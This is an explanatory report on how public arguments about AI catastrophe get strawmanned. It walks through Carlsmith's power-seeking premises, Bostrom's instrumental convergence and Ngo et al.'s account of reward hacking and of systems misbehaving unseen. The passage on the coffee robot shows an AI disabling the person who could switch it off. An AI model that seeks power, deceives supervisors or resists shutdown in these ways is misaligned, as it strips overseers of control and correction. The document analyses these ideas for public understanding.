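# Strawmanning and steelmanning in public arguments about AI catastrophe

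## Straw men, weak men and steel men

Researchers and philosophers who debate whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, set out their premises in papers and books. Journalists, politicians, campaigners and people on social media retell those arguments for a wider public, and often change the claims. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), posted a list of myths about AI risk after several articles had quoted him in somewhat misleading ways. The first myth was that he and his colleagues were certain AI would doom humanity. Armstrong himself claimed that the probability of AI "going bad" is not low enough to ignore.

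Showing one plausible way for humanity to survive is enough to refute the claim that doom is certain. It doesn't refute the claim that the chance of doom is too high to ignore, because anyone who makes that claim already accepts that humanity may survive. A critic who answers the claim of certainty and then declares Armstrong refuted is attacking a straw man, a misstated version of an opponent's argument treated as if it were the real one.

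The technical version of an argument is set out premise by premise in papers and books, for scrutiny. The popular version is the same argument as it appears in news stories, opinion pieces, speeches, social media and campaigns. Without judging either position, this report uses "skeptical" for writing that argues there is no serious risk of AI catastrophe and "alarmed" for writing that argues that there is.

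### Forms of distortion

Walton, in *The straw man fallacy* (1996), traces the straw man's first appearance in a logic textbook to 1956, although Aristotle had already required a serious debater to represent the other side's views faithfully. Walton adopts a three-part definition from the logicians Johnson and Blair: a critic attributes position Q to an opponent; the opponent in fact holds a different position, R; and the critic attacks Q as though the opponent held it. In Armstrong's case, Q is the claim that doom is certain, and R is the claim that the risk is too large to ignore.

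Dropping a qualifier is often enough to turn a position into a straw man. "Things of type F generally have property G" becomes "all things of type F have property G", so a single exception looks like a refutation. Walton connects this with an old fallacy, *secundum quid*, the neglect of qualifications that belong to a generalization. People can make the mistake honestly, especially when a speaker leaves a premise unstated and the critic has to fill it in.

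A critic can also mislead while quoting accurately. Talisse and Aikin, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), distinguished misstating an argument from misrepresenting the strength of the opposition by choosing a weak opponent. Such an opponent is usually called a weak man, a real but poor version of a position that the critic attacks as if it represented the whole. Aikin and Casey, in *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), illustrate this with locavorism, the movement for eating local food. A supporter gives several independent reasons, including saving fuel on transport and supporting local farms. The critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The rebuttal may be sound, but it doesn't address the other reasons.

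Weak men also harm bystanders, as Scott Alexander argues in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a quarrel on Tumblr in which Alice says she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who diagnosed herself after careful research because she could not get to a doctor, feels attacked. The frivolous self-diagnosers Alice describes do exist, but her contempt for them also harms Beth.

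A hollow man is a position that a critic attributes to unnamed people and that nobody identifiable holds. Aikin and Casey identify "some say" as the telltale phrase, and its vagueness protects the speaker from a charge of lying. But unnamed opponents can be real. American presidents, for example, by custom do not name their actual opponents in a State of the Union address.

### Why simplification is not yet distortion

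A popular version of a technical argument has to leave things out, so omission alone does not make it a straw man. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, borrows examples that show roughly where paraphrase becomes distortion. Barbara wants more support for young parents because having a child "means a lot of financial charges". Alexandre can fairly paraphrase her reason by saying that a child can be a financial weight or that parents are under economic pressure. If he says that a child means financial ruin, he exaggerates, and if he says that it is only about the money, he draws a conclusion from her silence about other reasons.

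Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, count a misrepresentation as a straw man only if it is used to refute someone, and Walton warns students against finding the fallacy in every misquotation. A journalist who admires Armstrong and wrongly reports that he foresees certain doom has misrepresented him but not strawmanned him, since the journalist is not trying to refute anything. A skeptic who then refutes the journalist's version and claims to have refuted Armstrong has strawmanned him.

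Aikin and Casey go further and hold that all three forms can be harmless. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to fix her intonation. Logic textbooks are full of arguments that no sensible person would make, because they are good practice. Ribeiro, in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), raised the same issue about teachers who choose weak opponents for their classes. Aikin and Casey find fault with these forms when the critic uses them to end the argument too early and make the opponent look incompetent. That account fits the weak man well, because the quotation is accurate and only the inference from it is bad. It fits misstatement less well, because a critic can be courteous and invite a reply but still refute the wrong claim.

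### Charity, steel men and the ideological Turing test

Under the principle of charity, a reader should choose the most reasonable interpretation of what a speaker may have meant, within what the speaker's words allow. Walton applies this to disputes in which the speaker is absent. He argues that whoever judges the dispute should keep strictly to the recorded words and give the speaker the benefit of the doubt between plausible readings.

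A steel man is the strongest version of an opponent's argument that one can build, whether or not the opponent holds it. Luke Muehlhauser's post *Better Disagreement*, an early source for the term, describes it as an improved argument that is harder to defeat than the original. Walton quotes a 1968 textbook by Vernon and Nissen that gives the practical reason for building one: a doctrine that has kept a large following for years probably has some merit, and a critic who knows only a ridiculous version of it underestimates the opposition. The essayist Paul Graham writes that a critic who answers something slightly different from what the author said should state this openly. Aikin and Casey, who call the improved argument an iron man, think it can mislead just as a straw man can.

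Other methods keep the opponent in the room. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, gives four rules that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints them. A critic should

1. restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target wishes to have put it that way;
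2. list the points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared;
3. mention anything learned from the target;
4. only then begin to criticize.

The economist Bryan Caplan turned a similar idea into a contest. His June 2011 post on Econlib, now also at Bet On It under the title *The Ideological Turing Test*, responded to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person in conversation. In Caplan's version, a person passes by stating a view they reject so well that its holders think they share it. He proposed to join five randomly chosen liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan added that a fair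 contest compares intellectuals with intellectuals and economists with economists, and that the criterion works poorly for highly idiosyncratic views.

A steel man can fail this test. Suppose a skeptic decides that the best case for AI risk is that terrorists could use AI to build weapons, and argues against that. It may well be a stronger argument than Armstrong's, but his colleagues would still recognize that the skeptic isn't one of them, because their worry is about what the AI itself would do.

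### Four questions for a charge of strawmanning

Charges of strawmanning are cheap, and the word covers several different faults. Four questions separate them.

1. Who, according to the critic, holds the view?
2. Do they hold it?
3. Does the altered part carry weight in the argument?
4. Would restoring it change the verdict?

Establishing who holds a view requires checking what people have written. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that nobody can detect a misrepresentation without knowing the correct representation, and Graham advises critics to find an actual quotation to disagree with. If the critic names nobody and no one can be found who holds the view, the target is a hollow man. If the people named hold a different view, it may be a straw man. If a few people hold the view and the critic attributes it to their whole side, it is a weak man, and the "altered part" is the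 better arguments that the critic left out.

The weight of the words a critic leaves out is easy to confuse with the verdict on the critic's objection. Missing words carry weight if they support something in the opponent's argument. The verdict is whether the objection still succeeds once those words are restored. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that an advanced AI "without special precautions" will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The phrase about precautions carries weight because it makes the prediction conditional. A critic who drops it and objects that engineers would install safeguards has not refuted Omohundro's claim, which allows for them. A critic who drops it and objects that goal-driven systems have no such tendencies has quoted carelessly, but restoring the phrase does not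 affect that objection.

### Armstrong's myths under the test

Armstrong listed nine myths and added two more. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had published a critique of arguments about AI catastrophe in 2014, judged all eleven in a reply and called five of them straw men, each for a different reason.

One of the myths is that humanity will survive because it always has. Loosemore replied that he had seen nobody of significance say so, and Armstrong names nobody who does. On their evidence, this is a hollow man, though a single quotation from someone making the claim would show otherwise. Another myth is that uncertainty about AI means safety. Loosemore conceded that "only a tiny minority" had said anything like it. If he is right, such people exist and Armstrong has picked a weak man.

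The myth that more intelligent machines will be more moral comes closest to a straw man in the strict sense. Loosemore pointed to papers by Mark Waser that discuss a tendency for greater intelligence to bring greater morality, and said that few people, if any, claim a guarantee. Armstrong's rebuttal addresses the guarantee. He argues that intelligent humans are not always moral, and that among billions of possible minds some may be both clever and dangerous. These counterexamples refute the claim that smarter machines will always be more moral, but not the claim that they usually will be. If the claim is only about a tendency, Armstrong can no longer say he has refuted it, and the dispute turns to AI itself. He can still ask whether anyone would stake the future of humanity on a tendency with exceptions. Loosemore's reply is that engineers design an AI's motives and need not wait to see how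 they turn out.

Armstrong also listed the belief that Terminator robots will be involved. Loosemore objected that journalists use pictures of the Terminator to catch the eye, and that nobody should call an illustration a myth. He is right about a picture above an accurate article, because the picture isn't being used to refute anyone. But his objection doesn't cover a writer who dismisses the risk because robots are clumsy, since Armstrong argues that the danger comes from intelligence, and his argument doesn't depend on robot bodies.

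The remaining use of the label "straw man" is a mistake. Armstrong denied that AIs must be evil to be dangerous, and said that most of the risk comes from indifferent or partly nice ones. Loosemore called this a straw man because, he said, his 2014 paper had shown that the idea of an indifferent AI is incoherent. That objection, good or bad, concerns whether Armstrong's own view is true, not whether he misreported someone else's.

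Loosemore called the opening myth, about certainty, merely "misleading". Armstrong had written that "we" are not certain. Loosemore asked who "we" were, and cited Omohundro's sentence, with its flat "will", as one of many similar passages from FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that works on AI risk. The charge of certainty is therefore a straw man when a critic aims it at Armstrong, but it is less clear whether it is one when aimed at the whole field. Omohundro's prediction applies only if precautions are not taken, though Loosemore complained, with some justice, that Omohundro gave no hint of what those precautions might be.

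The same problem with "we" affects Armstrong's denial that his side wants to stop AI research. One commenter under the post replied that he did want all of it stopped. A critic who presented that commenter as speaking for FHI would be attacking a weak man, but Armstrong could not speak for the commenter either. Armstrong's denial was true of his colleagues in 2015, but it does not cover people who have called for a halt since.

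Another commenter, a skeptic, wrote that the list included none of his own objections, except possibly the one about stopping research. He is only one reader, but his comment illustrates the main risk of such lists, which is that readers will mistake the "top" myths for skeptics' best arguments. Correcting beginners' errors is ordinary teaching, but a reader who makes that mistake will misunderstand the dispute even if every correction is right.

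### Positions with many versions

Readers can check an attack on a named paper against its text, but a general position has no such text. Walton quotes the logician Trudy Govier, who notes that with views such as feminism or evolutionary theory, readers must rely on background knowledge to decide what the position is. The case for AI risk has the same problem. Before Grace (2022) could list the holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she had to write the argument down herself, based on "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". Her outline gives several separate reasons to expect that such systems will pursue goals, including that goal-directed behavior is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally. Someone who believes the argument could accept one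 of these reasons and reject the other, and a critic who refuted only the rejected one would not have answered that person's case.

Critics can also mix different versions of an argument, an error the logician Augustus De Morgan described in 1847. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another premise from others, then attributes the conclusion to the whole party, although every member denies it. Armstrong comes close to this when he says that many of the proposed tricks for making AI safe contradict each other, since no AI can be both a mere tool and a sociable companion of humans. This is a fair warning that the proposals do not form one plan, but using it against someone who proposed only the tool would be unfair.

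Lewiński's more basic doubt is that sometimes the original claim has no exact meaning for a critic to misstate. He imagines a job candidate who claims to have written "a number of books". A hostile committee member counts one, while the candidate counts eight by including edited volumes and finished manuscripts. Neither has misrepresented the other, because the meaning of "book" is open and they are arguing about how to use the word. Armstrong's "AI going bad" is at least as open, and could mean extinction or something much less severe.

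Lewiński accepts that straw men exist. Someone who hears "bland" and answers "inedible" has changed the claim on any reading. But he thinks the standard for a fair interpretation depends on how much precision and charity the setting demands. A criminal trial calls for precise and severe reading, a classroom for precise and generous reading, and a political debate for loose and severe reading. The same harsh interpretation can therefore be fair to a witness but unfair to a student. Much of the public argument about AI takes place in settings of the last kind, where strawmanning is hardest to prove. When the record does not settle what someone meant, Walton advises giving a conditional verdict, tied to the evidence at hand. A conditional verdict on the objection that nobody can be sure of doom would be that it does not apply to what Armstrong wrote in 2015 but may well apply to other people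 who write about the same risk.

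## The technical argument for AI catastrophe

Critics have to guess how bad an outcome Armstrong meant by "AI going bad". Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more specific in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote out the argument for catastrophe as six numbered premises and gave each a probability.

In outline, the argument is that companies build AI systems that outperform the best people at work that confers power, such as research, military strategy and persuasion. The systems plan and act in pursuit of goals, some of which differ slightly from the ones their developers intended. Power helps with almost any goal, so the systems try to gain and keep it. People try to correct them and fail, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith thinks this loss would very probably be an existential catastrophe even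 if people survived it, because he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of the term, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

### The premises and their terms

Carlsmith's systems have three properties. Advanced capability means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Agentic planning means they make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model is reasonably accurate about what gaining or keeping power would achieve. He expects strong incentives to build such systems because much useful work seems to require planning. He mainly doubts this because collections of specialized programs that don't individually plan in this sense might do the same work.

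*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system as planning toward goals if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. A chess program that picks its moves by predicting which ones lead to a win would meet this definition.

Misalignment, unlike incompetence, is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. If a trading system loses money because it mispredicted a share price, Carlsmith calls its behavior unintended but not misaligned, since it was still trying to make money. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that some other definitions require very little. Under a definition that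 covers any goal undesirable from a human perspective, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but the argument for catastrophe requires much worse misalignment than that.

Training can give an AI system goals its developers didn't intend in at least two ways. First, the reward may be wrong. Ngo and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and the system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a system for opening boxes, each of which needed one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good way to open boxes. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the system kept collecting keys it had no use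 for. This failure, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A sufficiently intelligent machine therefore need not notice that its goal is foolish and drop it. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and an agent with a great deal of this skill could use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. He argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

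The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that high intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis is therefore compatible with the tendency Mark Waser discussed, for greater intelligence to bring greater morality. To show that dangerous goals are *likely*, one has to argue from how developers train AI systems.

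Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources, keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it will stop working toward the goal if it loses it. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately change a final goal so that a bargaining partner could trust it to keep a promise.

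Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran between two teams of simulated players. OpenAI rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither team got a reward for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to seize them, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith adds that the environment was very simple and that the trainers had not tried to discourage this behavior. The experiment shows that a system can learn to control resources without a reward for doing so, but it provides little evidence about systems whose developers are trying to prevent it.

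Joe Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence applies only to misaligned systems. If a capable, strategically aware system makes plans in pursuit of a problematic goal, he expects that "in general and by default" it will also seek power in unintended ways under some circumstances. Thorstad replies that an agent can find power useful and still not want it if getting it means disempowering humanity.

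The last step in the argument is that people fail to correct the problem, which Carlsmith doesn't treat as certain. He expects early accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and he thinks these could be enough. But capabilities might grow too quickly for people to learn from the accidents. Safer methods might cost more, which would give an advantage to developers who skip them. Some systems might also behave well as long as they expect people to catch misbehavior. Even knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee a solution. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, but climate change is still getting worse.

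Ngo and his co-authors also argue that when supervisors penalize the misbehavior they notice during training, they may teach a system either to behave well or to misbehave where they don't look, and that the two can look the same from the outside.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. All six concern the period up to 2070. The last column below shows their running product.

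| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
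| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit every premise.

Someone who reads only the fourth line of this table could wrongly report that Carlsmith sees a 65 percent chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster. He gives that figure only for a world in which the first three premises have already come true, and his overall probability of such a disaster by this route is 13.5 percent. The disaster in the fourth premise would be terrible, at roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, but it is far less severe than the end of human control described in the fifth.

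Because the total is a product, halving any one probability halves the total. A reader who thinks building safe systems will be fairly easy might lower the third premise from 40 to 10 percent, which reduces the total to 1.3 percent. Raising the same premise to 80 percent brings the total to 10.3 percent. A reader who is sure that such systems will be feasible would set the first premise at 100 percent and get 7.9 percent. Setting the sixth premise at 100 percent adds only about a quarter of a percentage point.

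Raising Carlsmith's probability for any one premise to 100 percent would bring the total to at most 13 percent, so anyone who puts the risk at 90 percent must disagree with him about several premises. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, would put the overall risk at 53 percent. To reach 90 percent, they would need to be more than 98 percent sure of each.

These exercises assume that a reader can change one premise's probability without changing the others, which is often unrealistic. Evidence that AI systems deceive their testers would be a reason to raise the probability of the third premise, and probably of the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises give totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah put in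 his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, later adjusted to about 4, and called the difference between their estimates tiny compared with the uncertainty.

A long list of premises can also make the overall probability too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain and the resulting underestimates multiply. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". As a partial check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three premises and assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He didn't think the check proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

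In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He left the six original probabilities unchanged, so they still multiply to 5 percent and no longer represent his view. In November 2025, as he moved to a job at the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. Critics misstate his position if they quote 5 percent as his current estimate or present a higher figure as the product of his six premises.

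### Other arguments from misaligned goals

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are critics of the alarmed position, complained that there is "no standard argument to respond to". The complaint has some merit, because even arguments closely related to Carlsmith's rely on different conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, for instance, starts from systems with *long-term* goals, a condition missing from Carlsmith's list of properties.

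Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, but it focuses on a more powerful AI than Carlsmith's argument requires. A superintelligence far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and Bostrom also describes what he calls a unipolar scenario, in which a single agent comes to dominate the world. Discussing the book's argument in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), John Danaher observed that Bostrom's defense of orthogonality relies on the idea that a superintelligence *could* have final goals that stay fixed and override everything else, and he stressed the word "could". Showing that engineers might build machines with flexible goals does not refute this claim about what is possible, although it would count against a prediction that every such machine will have fixed goals.

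Ngo and his co-authors had a different complaint, that most of the earlier literature relied on abstract concepts and ignored how developers now train AI. They assume a system that learns first from a large body of data and then from human feedback, with people judging its outputs and training favoring the kind they rate highly. Such feedback rewards a system for *appearing* harmless as well as for getting useful results. A system with situational awareness, meaning that it can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, could work out when its supervisors will miss a shortcut. The researchers distinguish this ability from awareness in the philosophical sense. They tested part of this ability by asking a version of GPT-4 about matters such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85 percent of the questions correctly.

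The paper's wording varies in strength. The abstract says that human-level AI "could" learn misaligned goals "without substantial effort to prevent it", and a later passage says that systems trained in this way "will likely" learn them. The paper says only that humanity "might" lose control. A critic can fairly hold the paper to its stronger wording about goals, but it would be unfair to present it as equally confident about catastrophe.

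*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more confident. Barnett and his co-authors chose to answer it as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, gives its thesis as losing control being the default outcome of building superhuman AI. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book claims that life on Earth will end if companies succeed in making AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

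The argument is that AI would kill people through indifference. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book's companion page *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It offers a guess that a superintelligence would not need subjective experience, but says the argument doesn't depend on this.

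Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* describes universal death as "the obvious thing that would happen", but also says that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves. That would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, which he thinks they lack. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, whereas Yudkowsky treats disaster as the default and asks what would have to go right to avoid it. In Yudkowsky's argument, more steps therefore make survival less likely.

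Toning this down in the name of fairness would be a mistake. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, someone suggested that a double-digit chance of ruin would be alarming enough. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism of the book had started the exchange, answered that a "10% chance of ruin" was not what the book argued for or what he had been arguing against. Defending the milder claim may be easier, but it doesn't answer a critic of the stronger one.

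### Gradual disempowerment

All the versions so far involve AI systems that seek power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any system to plot.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee, and consumers have money to buy it mainly because they too can do useful work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. People also steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but those methods have always relied on people being indispensable.

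Now suppose that AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that let AI make the decisions. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that get rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the process. Kulveit and his co-authors think that people might see this happening and still fail to stop it, because anyone who held back would lose out to those who didn't.

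In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a universal basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. The paper calls the overall risk "substantial" and says it could plausibly end in extinction.

They use "alignment" more broadly than Carlsmith does. An economy or a state can also be aligned, to the extent that it gives people what they want. They therefore think that aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions would not be enough. Every company's AI could do exactly what the company asks, while together these systems pushed people out. A typology of AI dangers, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by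 many agents.

### What each version needs

The table sets out what each version requires, and in the last column whether its authors treat catastrophe as nearly certain.

| Version | Consciousness | Hostility | Speed | A single system | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | No | Not for the two theses; yes for a sudden takeover | Only in the unipolar scenario | No |
| Carlsmith | No | No | No, though speed makes correction harder | No | No: about 5%, later above 10% |
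| Ngo and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if companies build it with anything like present knowledge |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | No | No, many systems | No |

The two disputed entries reflect a disagreement over how to read the book. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, associates the book's authors with an "uncontrollable intelligence explosion" in which one AI quickly becomes able to defeat all of humanity. She says most other researchers who worry about AI takeover find this much less convincing. In his summary on the podcast, Soares speaks of AIs in the plural and of the resources they use, and he doesn't mention speed or a single system.

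An objection can defeat the argument in one row without affecting the argument in another. If Thorstad is right about power-seeking, Carlsmith's fourth premise is doubtful, but Kulveit and his co-authors don't rely on that premise. A convincing argument that citizens would keep their political influence after losing their jobs would weaken the case for gradual disempowerment but barely change Carlsmith's calculation.

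Specialists also mix up versions of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Carlsmith's report among accounts in which AI systems "rapidly seize control". Carlsmith wrote that he focused less than some on very rapid escalation and did not consider a sudden takeoff essential to the argument. The description is inaccurate, but it isn't a straw man, because the paper mentions Carlsmith only as a contrast to the gradual scenarios it criticizes.

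## Sentience, malice and literal obedience

None of the technical versions of the argument depends on the AI being conscious or hostile. In popular writing, though, an AI usually harms people because it becomes conscious, hates people or wants to rule them, or carries out an order too literally. Each of these accounts comes from part of the technical argument, and both skeptical and alarmed writers repeat them.

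### Waking up

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) denies that AI will "spring to life and decide to murder the human race", as in the movies. He argues that AI has no wants or goals "because it's not alive", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who takes the risk seriously, also includes a machine becoming self-aware in the scenario. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), he discusses Skynet, the military computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He writes that a computer can obviously fire a missile, so the question is whether it is plausible that Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate" and "becomes self-aware".

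The technical claim assumes only that an AI has a goal in the sense that a chess program has one when it plans toward a win, and a chess program isn't alive. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) mentions the inner conscious life of an artificial mind only with the proviso "if it has one".

The distortion comes from ordinary vocabulary. Researchers write that a system has goals or is aware of its situation because English has no more convenient words. In people, goals and awareness come with desires and conscious experience, so a reader who takes the words in their everyday sense will conclude that a machine must be conscious before it can be dangerous.

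Andreessen argues that AI isn't alive, so it wants nothing, and therefore has no goals. The last step fails because the chess program has a goal without wanting anything. Without the remark about life, Andreessen is only asserting that AI has no goals. That assertion contradicts one of Carlsmith's premises, and a skeptic could support it with Carlsmith's own doubt about whether useful work requires systems that plan. Andreessen's other point, that AI is a technical development that responds to prompts, is a better reason than his comparison to a toaster, but it applies only to systems that wait for a prompt and then stop.

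Yglesias isn't refuting anyone, so his version isn't a straw man, but it does make the danger seem to depend on self-awareness. Even the plot of *Terminator 2* doesn't need that. In the film, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to unplug it, and it launches its missiles. An unconscious system that planned ahead to complete its mission would have the same reason to stop them.

### Hatred and domination

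In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. They said people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win it. But evolution also gave those ancestors a survival instinct, and AI systems never evolved. Intelligence alone "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants are clever and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. From this they concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

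Others make the same point with less reference to biology. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who favored light regulation and said that AI's possible harms "do not include an army of evil robots". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, traces the fear partly to "a Nietzschean will to power". Journalists have given these critics plenty of material. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported LeCun's complaint that every press article about AI used to carry a picture of the Terminator. As an example of the coverage he disliked, it linked to a story about "a Facebook chatbot that almost became evil".

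Bostrom's 2003 paper warned against reading human motives into machines. He wrote that people are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could serve humanity without any desire to revolt. In a 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that makes paperclips has no need to hate anyone, because people are "made out of atoms that it can use". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found Yudkowsky's summary of the orthogonality thesis too "jargony" to know whether he agreed with the rest. A reader who has the same difficulty with the summary can still follow a story about an AI that hates people.

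The technical argument is that a system with almost any goal may gather resources and avoid shutdown. When a person behaves like that, we look for fear, greed or ambition, and people who retell the argument tend to add one of these motives. LeCun and Zador then argue that AI will lack such a motive and conclude that it won't behave this way.

Their own account of intelligence doesn't support that conclusion. They write that intelligence provides "merely the means" to a goal and can serve whatever goals people set, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The next step in the technical argument is to consider what a very capable system would do if people set its goal slightly wrong.

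### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the public discussion after LeCun posted the article. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. In LeCun's summary of the argument, a robot "can't fetch you coffee if it's dead".

Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and a small example shows why. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. A person nearby has a probability *p* of switching it off first, unless the robot presses a button that disables that person. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the robot has no fear, hatred or love of power.

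LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build a superintelligent machine but stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people.

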